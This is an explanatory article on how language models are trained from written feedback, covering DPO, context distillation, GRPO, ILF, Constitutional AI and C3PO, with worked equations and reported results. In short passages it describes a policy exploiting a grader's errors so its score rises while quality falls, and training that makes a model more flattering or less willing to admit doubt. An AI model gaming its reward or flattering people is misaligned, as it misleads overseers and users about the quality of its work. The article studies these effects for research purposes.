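# Learning from written feedback in language model training, and the side effects of narrow feedback

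## How written feedback becomes a training signal

Written feedback is comment in ordinary language on a language model's output or behavior. It may come from a person, another model, or a program, which usually produces an error message. Developers use it to adjust a model that has already learned to write from a very large body of text. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives an everyday example: "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss."

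The simplest way to use this comment involves no training. The user's software pastes it into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers, for every later request. Stephan and colleagues point out that comments then pile up, long prompts are expensive to run, and it becomes hard to tell which comment applies to which request. Training would instead put the change into the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so the comment could be left out of the prompt. But a training algorithm adjusts weights to lower a numerical quantity, the loss, so a sentence about emojis first has to be converted into a number, and much of its content can be lost in the conversion.

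### Tokens, targets and scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the answer so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Drawing one token, appending it and repeating the step produces an answer y. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and since such products are tiny, researchers work with logarithms, which add:

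```
log π(y | x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)
```

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is everything before it. The symbol π stands for the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained, treated here as a probability distribution over answers. An answer with a log-probability of −20 has a probability of about two in a billion, which is normal for all but very short texts.

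Supervised fine-tuning makes a target answer y more probable given a prompt x by minimizing the loss −log π(y | x). The target usually doesn't come from the current model. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) describes this as a weakness, because the model is trained to continue partial answers it didn't write, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers without a target to copy, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Researchers call this training on-policy because the answers come from the current model. The score, called the reward, has to be a single number.

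Both kinds of training often include a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence:

```
KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p(i) · log( p(i) / q(i) )
```

Suppose that after "See you at three" the model gives an emoji and a full stop a probability of 0.5 each. With the comment about the boss in its prompt, it gives the emoji 0.1 and the full stop 0.9. The divergence of the second distribution from the first is 0.1 · log 0.2 + 0.9 · log 1.8, or about 0.37. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Swapping them gives about 0.51, because the sum weights each token by its probability under the distribution named first.

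### From a preference pair to a loss

People who couldn't write the ideal email can often still pick the better of two. Their choice gives a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. A pair can also come directly from a written comment. In C3PO, a method by Stephan and colleagues, the model's revised draft is the chosen answer and its original draft is the rejected one.

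To learn from pairs, one needs an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

```
P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),   where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

Equal rewards mean an even chance, and a gap of 2 means that the better answer wins about 88% of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to fit people's choices. They then train the policy to maximise

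```
average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)
```

where π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it was at the start, and β sets the price of moving away from it. The penalty is there for good reason. A reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their starting point is that the penalised objective has an exact solution. For any reward r, the best policy is

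```
π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)
```

That is, each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. (The objective, rewritten, equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), and this is largest when π and π* coincide.) Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it runs over every possible answer. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

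```
r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)
```

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a human choice that contains nothing except the policy and the reference model. Asking for the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable gives the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

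```
loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )
```

averaged over all pairs. Each of the two logarithms measures how much more likely an answer has become since the start. The quantity inside σ is the margin.

In one example pair, the chosen answer is an email to the boss without emojis, and the rejected answer is an email with them. The reference model assigns them log-probabilities of −20 and −18, so the email with emojis starts out about seven times as likely. After some training, the log-probabilities are −19 and −21. The chosen answer has gained 1 and the rejected one has lost 3, a difference of 4. Multiplying this by β = 0.1 gives a margin of 0.4. The loss is −log σ(0.4), about 0.51, down from 0.69 before training, when the margin was zero.

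Gradient descent on the loss pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight of σ(−margin). In the example this weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.40, because pairs that the policy already orders correctly count less as their margin grows. The loss depends only on the margin, so log-probabilities of −21 and −23 would have given the same margin of 0.4, even though the preferred email would then be less likely than it was at the start. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the many variants of DPO by the component of the loss that each one changes.

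### Distilling a prompt into the weights

A model with the emoji comment in its prompt already behaves roughly as the user wants. Context distillation makes use of this. It trains a model without the added text to answer as it would with the text there. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the term, with a fixed piece of text as the context and a KL divergence as the loss. For a model that answers requests, the average runs over prompts, as in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023):

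```
loss = average over x of KL( π₀(· | x, c) ‖ π(· | x) )
```

Here c is the added text and π₀ is the original model, which acts as teacher. The student π sees only x.

Context distillation aims to make a model behave as it would with the text c in its prompt, which differs from fine-tuning the model on c itself. Askell and colleagues explain the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list assigns higher probability to such lists, but does not open its next answer with 64. In the same way, fine-tuning on the sentence "Don't use emojis" teaches a model to write that sentence, while context distillation aims to teach it to avoid emojis.

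Stephan and colleagues describe a version that takes less compute, which they call supervised context distillation. The teacher writes an answer with c in its context, and the student is fine-tuned on that answer. Averaged over many such answers, this loss has the same gradient as the KL loss, because the two differ only by a term that does not depend on the student. However, a single answer shows only which token the teacher sampled at each position, while the full distribution also gives the probability of every alternative.

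*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell and colleagues, 2022) generalized the idea into a framework that includes a single fixed prompt as a special case. In more recent work, the student writes the text on which it is compared with the teacher. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applies this to system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The text added to the teacher's prompt can also be a critique of the answer the student has just given. The same model then serves as both teacher and student, as in the SDPO method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026).

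### One score for a whole answer

When the signal is a score, the training algorithm needs to know whether a given score is good for that prompt. A 0.6 may be excellent on a hard request and poor on an easy one. The advantage answers this question: it is the reward minus what one could have expected. Older methods train a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, replaces that network with an average. The policy writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, and answer i has the advantage

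```
A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)
```

Suppose the policy drafts four emails to the boss, and a checker gives 1 to a draft without emojis and 0 to any other. If only one draft has no emojis, the mean reward is 0.25, so that draft has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in a draft in proportion to that draft's advantage. It also limits the size of each step and includes a KL penalty that discourages the policy from moving far from the reference model.

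Every token in a draft gets the same advantage, so the polite greeting in a failed email receives −0.25 just as the emoji does. If all four drafts open with the same greeting, the updates to it roughly cancel, since 0.75 and three times −0.25 add up to zero. If a greeting happens to occur only in failed drafts, it becomes less likely too, and only more samples can correct this. If all four drafts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even if a reader could have explained what went wrong.

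Shao and colleagues also divided each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found to introduce a bias. The division roughly triples every advantage in a group of eight with seven successes, but only doubles them in an evenly split group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, uses the same seven-to-one split to explain that this is undesirable because prompts where nearly all attempts get the same result receive the most weight and evenly split prompts the least. Hübotter and colleagues omit this division, which is why the advantages above are 0.75 and −0.25.

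### Four conversions and their losses

So the comment about emojis can reach the weights as a target text, a preference pair, a token-level signal or a grader's score.

A target text is a rewritten email that the model is fine-tuned on. Nothing in the email indicates that the lack of emojis is what matters, so the model learns to imitate the greeting, length and sign-off just as much. The training also includes no information about what was wrong with the original.

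A preference pair includes the original response as the rejected answer, so the data show which way the response should change. But the pair reduces the written feedback to a label for which answer is preferred. If the feedback asked for an email without emojis and the revision is also shorter and stiffer, the pair rewards shortness and stiffness along with the missing emojis.

With a token-level signal, only the teacher's prompt contains the comment. The student is trained on how the comment changes the teacher's probabilities at each token, ideally a lot at the emoji and very little at the boss's name. It therefore doesn't receive the reasons given in the comment, or any part of the comment that the teacher fails to interpret.

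A grader is a model that reads one or more comments and then scores new answers. This suits cases where good comments are scarce, since a grader can go on scoring after the expert has left. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, build such graders for tasks like story writing. However, information is lost when the grader reduces everything it has read to one number. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, imagine one critique that calls an answer redundant but correct and another that calls it compact but full of typos. Both might become a score of 0.8. A remark like "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" has no obvious score. The grader also makes errors, and a policy that trains against it for long enough will learn to exploit them. The score then keeps rising while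 the true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation.

Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, arrange training methods by how much they compress feedback. At one end are methods that keep the whole critique as an input to the model. Luo and colleagues, for example, train a model to produce an answer given a prompt and the feedback that answer received. Users later ask for good answers by putting praise before the request. At the other end are preference pairs, though this placement seems to understate how much a pair made from a comment can preserve. Two drafts that differ only in their emojis convey most of what a user wanted to say about emojis, whereas two drafts written independently would convey much less of it. How much of the feedback survives depends on how carefully someone made the pair, as well as on its format.

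All four conversions risk losing the condition "when drafting emails to my boss". An email without emojis does not show that messages to friends should keep theirs. Only the choice of prompts can bring a comment's limits into the training data.

### Rules, critiques and unintended changes

The emoji comment is a general rule, while "The second paragraph of this draft repeats the first" is a critique of one particular answer. They pose different problems for training. A critique comes with its prompt and answer, but it is unclear how broadly the model should apply it to other prompts. A rule comes with no prompts, so someone has to invent requests to which it applies and decide where it stops applying.

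Stephan and colleagues sort prompts by whether the feedback applies to them. In-scope prompts are ones it applies to, such as a request for an email to the boss. Near-scope prompts are similar but fall outside the rule, such as a request for a birthday message to a colleague. Out-of-scope prompts are unrelated, such as a question about when the Haitian revolution began. Overgeneralisation means applying feedback where it was not meant to apply. To measure it, they compare a model's answers to near-scope and out-of-scope prompts before and after training, and score how much adherence to the feedback has changed. They take the absolute value of the change, so a birthday message that gains emojis counts against the method as much as one that loses them.

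Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities during training on something new, such as when a model becomes worse at fractions. It differs from overgeneralisation, where a model applies feedback too broadly, for example by stripping emojis from birthday messages. Researchers check for forgetting by testing abilities such as mathematics or programming before and after training. One common precaution, which Cui and colleagues describe, is to add a KL penalty to the fine-tuning loss, which discourages the model from moving far from the original.

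Counting emojis in birthday messages won't reveal a loss of arithmetic ability, and a perfect arithmetic score won't reveal that the model has stopped using emojis everywhere. Training can also have side effects that neither test measures. A model might become more flattering, or less willing to admit doubt, after training on emails in which nobody mentioned either trait. The KL divergence from the reference model on unrelated prompts would probably reflect such a change, but it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. To find out whether a change is harmful, someone has to think of the trait and test for it.

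## Fine-tuning on revised answers

The oldest of these methods is fine-tuning on an answer that a model has rewritten to fit a critique. Researchers developed it between 2022 and 2024. Later methods turn the critique into preference pairs or token-level signals instead, and plain fine-tuning on revisions performs worse than these methods in comparisons from 2026. Many of the later methods still include the older method's steps and try to fix its weaknesses.

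### Imitation learning from language feedback

Scheurer and colleagues introduced the procedure in a 2022 workshop paper, applying it to summaries. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) extended it to computer programs in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, where they call it imitation learning from language feedback (ILF).

In one example, the model was asked for a function that adds up every other number in a list, but it wrote one that adds up all of them. A human annotator pointed out the mistake and suggested stepping through the list two at a time. A second model, the reviser, read the task, the faulty program and the comment, and wrote a new program. The new program passed its tests, so it became a training example, and fine-tuning taught the original model to produce it from the task description alone. In context distillation terms, the faulty program and the comment are the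 text that only the teacher sees.

Chen and colleagues tested this with CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion weights, on 974 short Python exercises. The model wrote 30 programs for each exercise, and for 321 exercises all 30 were wrong. For each of these 321 exercises, annotators picked one program, commented on it and corrected it. This took 27 minutes and cost $23 per program on average. Of the results, 195 passed the quality checks.

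When given one worked example in its prompt, CodeGen-Mono itself produced repairs that passed the tests only 2.0% of the time. It did use the comments, since the rate fell to 0.4% when the researchers replaced them with comments on other programs. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on 44 of the human corrections raised the rate to 19%. This copy produced at least one passing program for 78 of 128 further exercises. The researchers trained the final model only on those 78 programs, one per exercise.

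For 100 other exercises, the table gives the chance that a single program is correct and the chance that at least one of ten is correct.

| Training data for CodeGen-Mono | One program | Ten programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| The benchmark's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Comments and revisions by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model (two examples in its prompt) | 25% | 59% |
| Human comments, human revisions | 33% | 68% |
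| Human comments, model revisions (ILF) | 36% | 68% |

ILF raised the model's score by ten points, from 26% before any training to 36%, although the paper's headline figure is a rise from 22% to 36%. The three-point difference between human and model revisions is too small to mean much on 100 exercises. More surprisingly, training on correct solutions from the benchmark didn't improve the model's first-try score. Chen and colleagues suspect that these solutions were too unlike the model's own code. They found that more of the benchmark's solutions contained code to which CodeGen-Mono assigned very low probability, whereas a revision changes only part of the model's own program.

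### Revisions as samples from an ideal model

Chen and colleagues also give the procedure a mathematical reading. They imagine an ideal model whose probability for an answer grows with the answer's quality r:

```
π*(y | x) = exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)
```

This is the best policy from the derivation of DPO, without the factor π_ref. As in context distillation, minimising KL(π* ‖ π) amounts to supervised fine-tuning on answers drawn from π*. Nobody can draw answers from π*, but ILF draws them from a distribution that should be closer to it than the model's own:

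```
q(y₁ | x) = Σ_{y₀, f}  π(y₀ | x) · p(f | x, y₀) · π_reviser(y₁ | x, y₀, f)
```

Here y₀ is the first answer, f the comment and y₁ the revision. Since the revisions come from q instead of π*, each one should count in proportion to π*(y₁ | x) / q(y₁ | x), a correction known as importance sampling. But q sums over every possible first answer and comment, so nobody can compute it either. Chen and colleagues assume that it is about the same for all revisions, which leaves weights that depend only on quality. At β = 0.1, three revisions with qualities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. At β = 0.01 the best revision takes practically all the weight, and the loss becomes

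```
loss = −log π( best y₁ | x )
```

which is ordinary fine-tuning on the best revision.

The assumption about q matters a lot because it removes the correction for the reviser's habits. If a reviser tends to write long summaries, nothing discounts them. Without π_ref, nothing ties this ideal model to the old one either, so something else has to protect old abilities, such as a short training run or extra data.

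### Summaries and the choice of a revision

Summaries can't be checked with pass-or-fail tests as programs can, so Chen and colleagues used a language model to choose the revision. Their annotators read summaries of 5,000 Reddit posts and described the most important shortcoming of each summary. An OpenAI model, text-davinci-001, wrote five revisions per summary. The researchers then prompted the same model, in five different wordings, to judge whether each revision was an improvement that incorporated the comment, and kept the one with the highest average probability of "yes".

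This selection added little. Human judges preferred the selected revision to a random one 56% of the time. Choosing the longest revision instead would have raised that to 65%.

The researchers then fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, on the selected revisions. Judges preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 31.3% of cases. Fine-tuning on the human-written summaries gave 28.9%, and fine-tuning on the unrevised first drafts gave 27.3%, each with an error of about 1.7 points. So fine-tuning without feedback achieved most of the 31.3%, and the comments added about four points.

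Chen and colleagues trained a reward model on plain comparisons between summaries and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from text-davinci-001. The chosen summaries beat those from every fine-tuned model, even though text-davinci-001 had no further training. Picking the best of 64 from the ILF model raised the win rate to 50.8%, about level with human writers, although that figure comes from a separate evaluation with different comparison summaries.

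Results also depended on who wrote the comments. In the 2022 paper, 100 comments were enough for the fine-tuned model to beat text-davinci-001, but the researchers wrote those comments themselves and often described what the revision should contain. With 100 comments from hired annotators, the fine-tuned model did worse than text-davinci-001.

### Critiques that the model writes itself

If a model can criticise its own answers, people don't have to write the comments. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic used this idea in *Constitutional AI* to make an assistant less harmful. People still set the standards in 16 short written principles, but they did not label any answers as harmful.

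The process starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful and prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The assistant then follows a fixed instruction to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Following another instruction, it rewrites the answer without the harmful content and advises against the plan. The assistant can repeat these steps on the revised answer, with a new principle drawn at random.

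Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, about three quarters of them machine-written. They then fine-tuned a model on the revisions from all four rounds, with only the original conversation as input. Self-critique distillation, in which a model revises its answers using its own critiques and is then trained to produce the revised answers directly, began with this work.

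The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. After each further revision, reward models scored the answers as more harmless but less helpful. Crowdworkers found the fine-tuned model less harmful than the original assistant. It was more harmful and less helpful than a model trained by reinforcement learning on human labels for harmlessness and helpfulness. Bai and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned model further by reinforcement learning, using a model's judgments of which of two answers better fitted a principle.

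"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" also tested asking for a revision without a critique. Critiques improved the revisions for small models, but for large ones the harmlessness scores were nearly the same either way. On inspection, many of the largest model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally better than its first answers. This is likely because the instruction to revise already names the problem. A model told to "remove the harmful content" needs no further guidance when the harm is obvious, but a model told to "fix the program" still has to find the bug.

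### What a revised answer leaves out

Chen and colleagues describe ILF as an on-policy signal because the comments address the model's own mistakes. But the targets are off-policy because another model wrote them, so the student still gets no practice at continuing its own partial answers. This problem is small when the reviser is a copy of the student that changes a few lines, and larger when the reviser is a much stronger model with its own way of writing.

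The model also learns nothing from failed revisions. In the programming experiment, the reviser found no working program for 50 of the 128 exercises, so the comments on those 50 never reached the final model. Chen and colleagues' count of 122 pieces of training feedback, 44 for the reviser and 78 for the final model, excludes these 50. They also found that the reviser succeeded less often as the number of bugs mentioned in the comment rose. The training set therefore over-represents easy repairs, and the model learns least from the exercises it got most wrong. The training set also excludes the faulty programs, so no term in the loss directly lowers their probability.

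A revised answer also doesn't show which prompts the feedback applies to. This problem is easy to overlook in the ILF experiments because the final model only writes programs or only writes summaries, so the feedback applies to every prompt. Bai and colleagues had to deal with it because they were training a general assistant. To keep as much helpfulness as possible, they mixed about 271,000 ordinary helpful answers with about 731,000 revisions. The ordinary answers show the model where to keep behaving as before. Chen and colleagues saw signs of a related problem with repeated rounds, in which a model fine-tuned on new feedback may occasionally forget older feedback.

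### Keeping the feedback in the prompt

A model can also learn from its bad answers if the training data label them as bad. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala et al., 2024) describes ALT (alignment with textual feedback), which puts the feedback in front of the prompt and trains the model to produce the answer that received it. A rude reply then becomes an example of what follows the word "toxic". In the next round, the model writes new answers with "nontoxic" in its prompt, a feedback source labels them, and training continues. Users later put "nontoxic" in front of their requests. The loss can also include a KL penalty against the starting model.

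Abadal Lloret and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Large, with labels derived from an automatic toxicity score. They generated 25 continuations of each prompt and took the worst score for each prompt, which averaged 0.082. They compare this with 0.218 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but that figure comes from earlier work, and the scoring service has changed since. When they rescored Quark, another older method, its figure fell from 0.196 to 0.148. Quark uses the same kind of training with abstract symbols instead of words, so the difference between its rescored 0.148 and the new method's 0.082 is better evidence that words help.

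On Reddit summaries, ALT matched PPO in comparisons judged by GPT-4, using 19,000 training prompts to PPO's 116,000. However, it generated 96 summaries per prompt and trained on only ten of them.

In both tests the feedback was one of five fixed labels, such as "Excellent" or "Horrible", which a program assigned from a numerical score. When GPT-3.5 wrote free-form comments on the summaries instead, the model was no better after six rounds than at the start, with a win rate of 51% against its earlier version. Abadal Lloret and colleagues suspect the comments were the cause, since GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory assessments of the same summary.

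Luo and colleagues had more success with free comments in 2025. Their model, the feedback-conditional policy, aims at

```
π(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · p(c | x, y)
```

where c is the comment in the prompt and p(c | x, y) is the chance that a reviewer would write it about the answer y. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and a reviewer would praise A in 10% of cases and B in 90%. With praise in the prompt, the products are 0.08 and 0.18, so the policy should give B about 69% of the time. The same formula follows from the penalised reward objective behind DPO, if the reward is the log-probability of praise and β is 1.

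The offline stage needs none of these probabilities. The reference model writes answers, a reviewer comments on them, and training maximises log π(y | x, c) over the resulting triples. Because answers and comments appear in the data as often as the reference model and reviewer produce them, the best fit is the formula above. In the online stage, called bootstrapping, the model writes new answers with praise in its prompt. The reviewer comments on these answers, and training pairs each one with the comment it actually received, so a bad answer becomes an example of what to write when the prompt contains criticism.

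Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with GPT-5-nano as the reviewer. The base model averaged 27.0% across five mathematics tests. The offline stage raised this to 28.8%, less than the 30.4% from fine-tuning on correct answers. Bootstrapping then raised it to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO using numerical scores from the same reviewer. On three general reasoning tests, bootstrapping scored 47.8% and the best score-based method scored 47.5%. Both comparisons are ties, and the result depends on the settings, since a run with smaller batches of prompts reached only 35.3% in mathematics.

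Luo and colleagues describe their method in the paper's title as learning without scalar rewards, and the loss contains no scores. But they did use scores to prepare the data. They used them to decide which comments counted as praise, and in the offline stage they chose one correct and one incorrect answer per prompt.

The comment in the prompt strongly affects how well Luo and colleagues' model performs. On one mathematics test, the model scored 68.5% with praise in its prompt and 17.1% with a comment calling the answer incoherent, while the base model scored 63.8%. The risk is that the model may produce whatever its prompt suggests. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained in this way may learn to follow critiques even when the critiques are wrong. The online stage can also amplify a preference in the comments. When the praise mentioned conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers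 and received more praise for conciseness. Training became unstable, and Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length.

### Writing critiques or reading them

Critique fine-tuning, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model to write critiques instead of revised answers. The input is a question and a flawed answer, and the target output is a teacher's comment on that answer. Learning to explain errors is meant to help the model make fewer of them.

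Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, report that training a model to write critiques can damage its other abilities. After training on 50,000 critiques by GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, fell from 76.9% to 55.6% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The researchers attribute this to format drift, in which a model that has learned to comment on answers moves away from the format of giving them. The training loss also jumped at the start, as one would expect from an unfamiliar task. Luo and colleagues saw a proportionally larger drop in average mathematics score, from 27.0% to 9.1%, when they trained Qwen2.5-7B to write brief, general critiques.

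In critique-guided distillation, the student reads the critique instead. It writes an answer, a larger teacher model criticises that answer and then improves it, and the student learns to produce the improved version:

```
loss = −log π( improved answer | prompt, student's answer, critique )
```

At inference, the student sees only the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B still scored 76.1% on IFEval after this training. This supports the format-drift explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the two models also had different teachers and amounts of data, and the paper gives no IFEval score for critique fine-tuning with the same teacher.

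This student averaged 46.9% on five mathematics tests, compared with 43.7% after fine-tuning on answers that the teacher wrote from the prompt alone. The reason this works is not obvious, since the loss never trains the model on the bare prompt it will later receive. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues suggest that learning to correct errors shapes how the model represents the problem, but they offer this as an intuition and do not prove it.

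The paper's best evidence that the critiques matter comes from a smaller experiment with about 10,000 problems, in which only the critique varied and the students' answers and the improved answers stayed fixed. On AMC23, a set of 40 contest questions, accuracy was 31.7% with critiques of the student's actual error, 26.7% with one generic sentence as the critique, and 18.3% with critiques of unrelated problems. On a larger test with 500 questions, the order was the same but the gaps were much smaller, at 55.5%, 54.0% and 53.3%.

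## Direct preference optimisation from one sentence of feedback

Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO), which Stephan and colleagues published in February 2024, uses one sentence of feedback as its only human input. It addresses two weaknesses of fine-tuning on revisions alone by training on the original answer as well as the revision, and by adding prompts to which the feedback doesn't apply.

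### From a sentence to a dataset

In the paper's main example, a user wants specific Python coding questions answered with a code snippet and no explanation. GPT-4 first lists categories a little broader than the topic of the feedback, such as data structures in various languages. For each category, it then writes in-scope prompts, such as "Write a basic Queue class in Python", and near-scope prompts, such as "What good C++ libraries are there for trees?" or "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" Out-of-scope prompts, such as a request to explain relativity in a paragraph, come from an existing dataset and are the same for every piece of feedback.

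GPT-4 writes only the prompts, and the model in training writes all the answers. For an in-scope prompt, the model gives its usual answer, perhaps a Queue class followed by three paragraphs of explanation. It then reads the prompt, this answer and the feedback, writes two or three sentences about what to change, and produces a revision. The revision and the original form a preference pair. For near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, the model answers once, without seeing the feedback, and these answers are examples of behavior to preserve.

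GPT-4 also determines where the feedback stops applying, and it can make mistakes. Its instructions for near-scope prompts include an example where the topic to avoid is the quality of Airbus planes. The example's first list includes a request for a news story about an Airbus crash caused by poor quality, and a corrected list changes the plane to a Boeing. GPT-4 has to check its own list in the same way. The user isn't involved in this step, so someone who also wanted bare snippets for questions about R would have to say so in the original feedback.

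The training loss has three terms:

```
loss = DPO loss on the in-scope pairs
     + λ₁ · average of −log π( original answer | out-of-scope prompt )
     + λ₂ · average of −log π( original answer | near-scope prompt )
```

The second and third terms are ordinary fine-tuning losses on the model's own old answers. Stephan and colleagues found that both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, had to be above zero, and they set λ₁ to 0.2. Raising λ₂ above 0.1 made the model follow the feedback much less and reduced overgeneralisation only a little further.

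### The reward implied by the pairs

Nobody judges these pairs. The revision always counts as better, simply because of how it came about, and this makes it possible to work out what reward the pairs imply. Let π⁻ be the original model and π⁺ the same model when it revises its answers to fit the feedback. Suppose a pair contains one answer from each, drawn independently, and a reader who knows both distributions has to guess which answer is the revision. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is y rather than y′ is

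```
P(y is the revision) = π⁺(y)·π⁻(y′) / [ π⁺(y)·π⁻(y′) + π⁺(y′)·π⁻(y) ]
```

Dividing this by the probability of the opposite case and taking the logarithm gives

```
log-odds = log( π⁺(y) / π⁻(y) ) − log( π⁺(y′) / π⁻(y′) )
```

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between two rewards. The pairs therefore fit that model exactly, with the reward

```
r(x, y) = log( π⁺(y | x) / π⁻(y | x) )
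```

plus any constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. An answer has a high reward if the feedback makes the model more likely to give it, whether or not it is a good answer. A single pair records only which answer is preferred, but a large set of pairs implies a separate reward for every possible answer.

The best policy for this reward follows from the formula behind DPO, with the original model as the reference model:

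```
π*(y | x) ∝ π⁻(y | x) · ( π⁺(y | x) / π⁻(y | x) )^(1/β)
```

Suppose there are only three possible answers to the Queue question: bare code, code with a one-line remark, and code with a long explanation.

| | Bare code | Short remark | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, π⁻ | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Revising model, π⁺ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Best policy, β = 2 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
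| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The feedback multiplies the three probabilities by 3, 1 and 0.2. Setting β = 0.5 squares these factors to 9, 1 and 0.04. Multiplying them by the original probabilities gives 1.8, 0.3 and 0.02, and dividing each product by their sum gives the last row.

At β = 1 the best policy is the revising model, which is also what context distillation aims for. At β = 2 it lies between the two models. When β is below 1, it goes further than the revising model and exaggerates whatever the feedback changed. Stephan and colleagues used β = 0.1, which raises the factors to the tenth power and would give bare code more than 99.99% of the probability. Training for a single pass through a small dataset probably stops well short of this. In their trials, a β of 0.05 led to less adherence and more overgeneralisation, while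 0.15 and 0.25 only reduced adherence.

They confirmed the formula in a toy problem with 100 possible answers and 100 million pairs. C3PO doesn't quite meet the assumption that the two answers are drawn independently, because the model writes each revision with the original in its context. For example, if the original builds a queue from a list, the revision probably does too. The formula is therefore only approximate for C3PO, but the dependence may well be useful, because the two answers differ less in ways unrelated to the feedback.

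### Measuring overgeneralisation

Stephan and colleagues used 100 pieces of feedback, each meant to apply only in certain situations. They wrote half themselves, including "Always use some heart or kiss emoji when texting my girlfriend Maddie", and GPT-4 wrote the rest. They trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model, for each piece of feedback. Each piece had 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope examples, and they kept a fifth of the prompts in each category for testing.

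The tests compare the new and original models' answers to the same prompt. For 14 pieces of feedback, such as those about length or particular words, the researchers use a simple rule to check whether each answer complies. The score is 1 if only the new answer complies, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. For the other 86, GPT-4 rates on a five-point scale which answer implements the feedback better, and the researchers convert the rating to a score from −1 to 1.

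The adherence score is the average over in-scope test prompts. The score for change elsewhere is the average of the absolute values over near-scope and out-of-scope prompts. The overall score gives both equal weight:

```
overall = ( adherence + 1 − change elsewhere ) / 2
```

A model that follows the feedback perfectly and changes nothing else would score 1, while one whose answers stay the same would score 0.5, with zero adherence and zero change.

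| Method | Adherence | Change elsewhere | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Context distillation | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| Context distillation with negatives | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| Plain DPO | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

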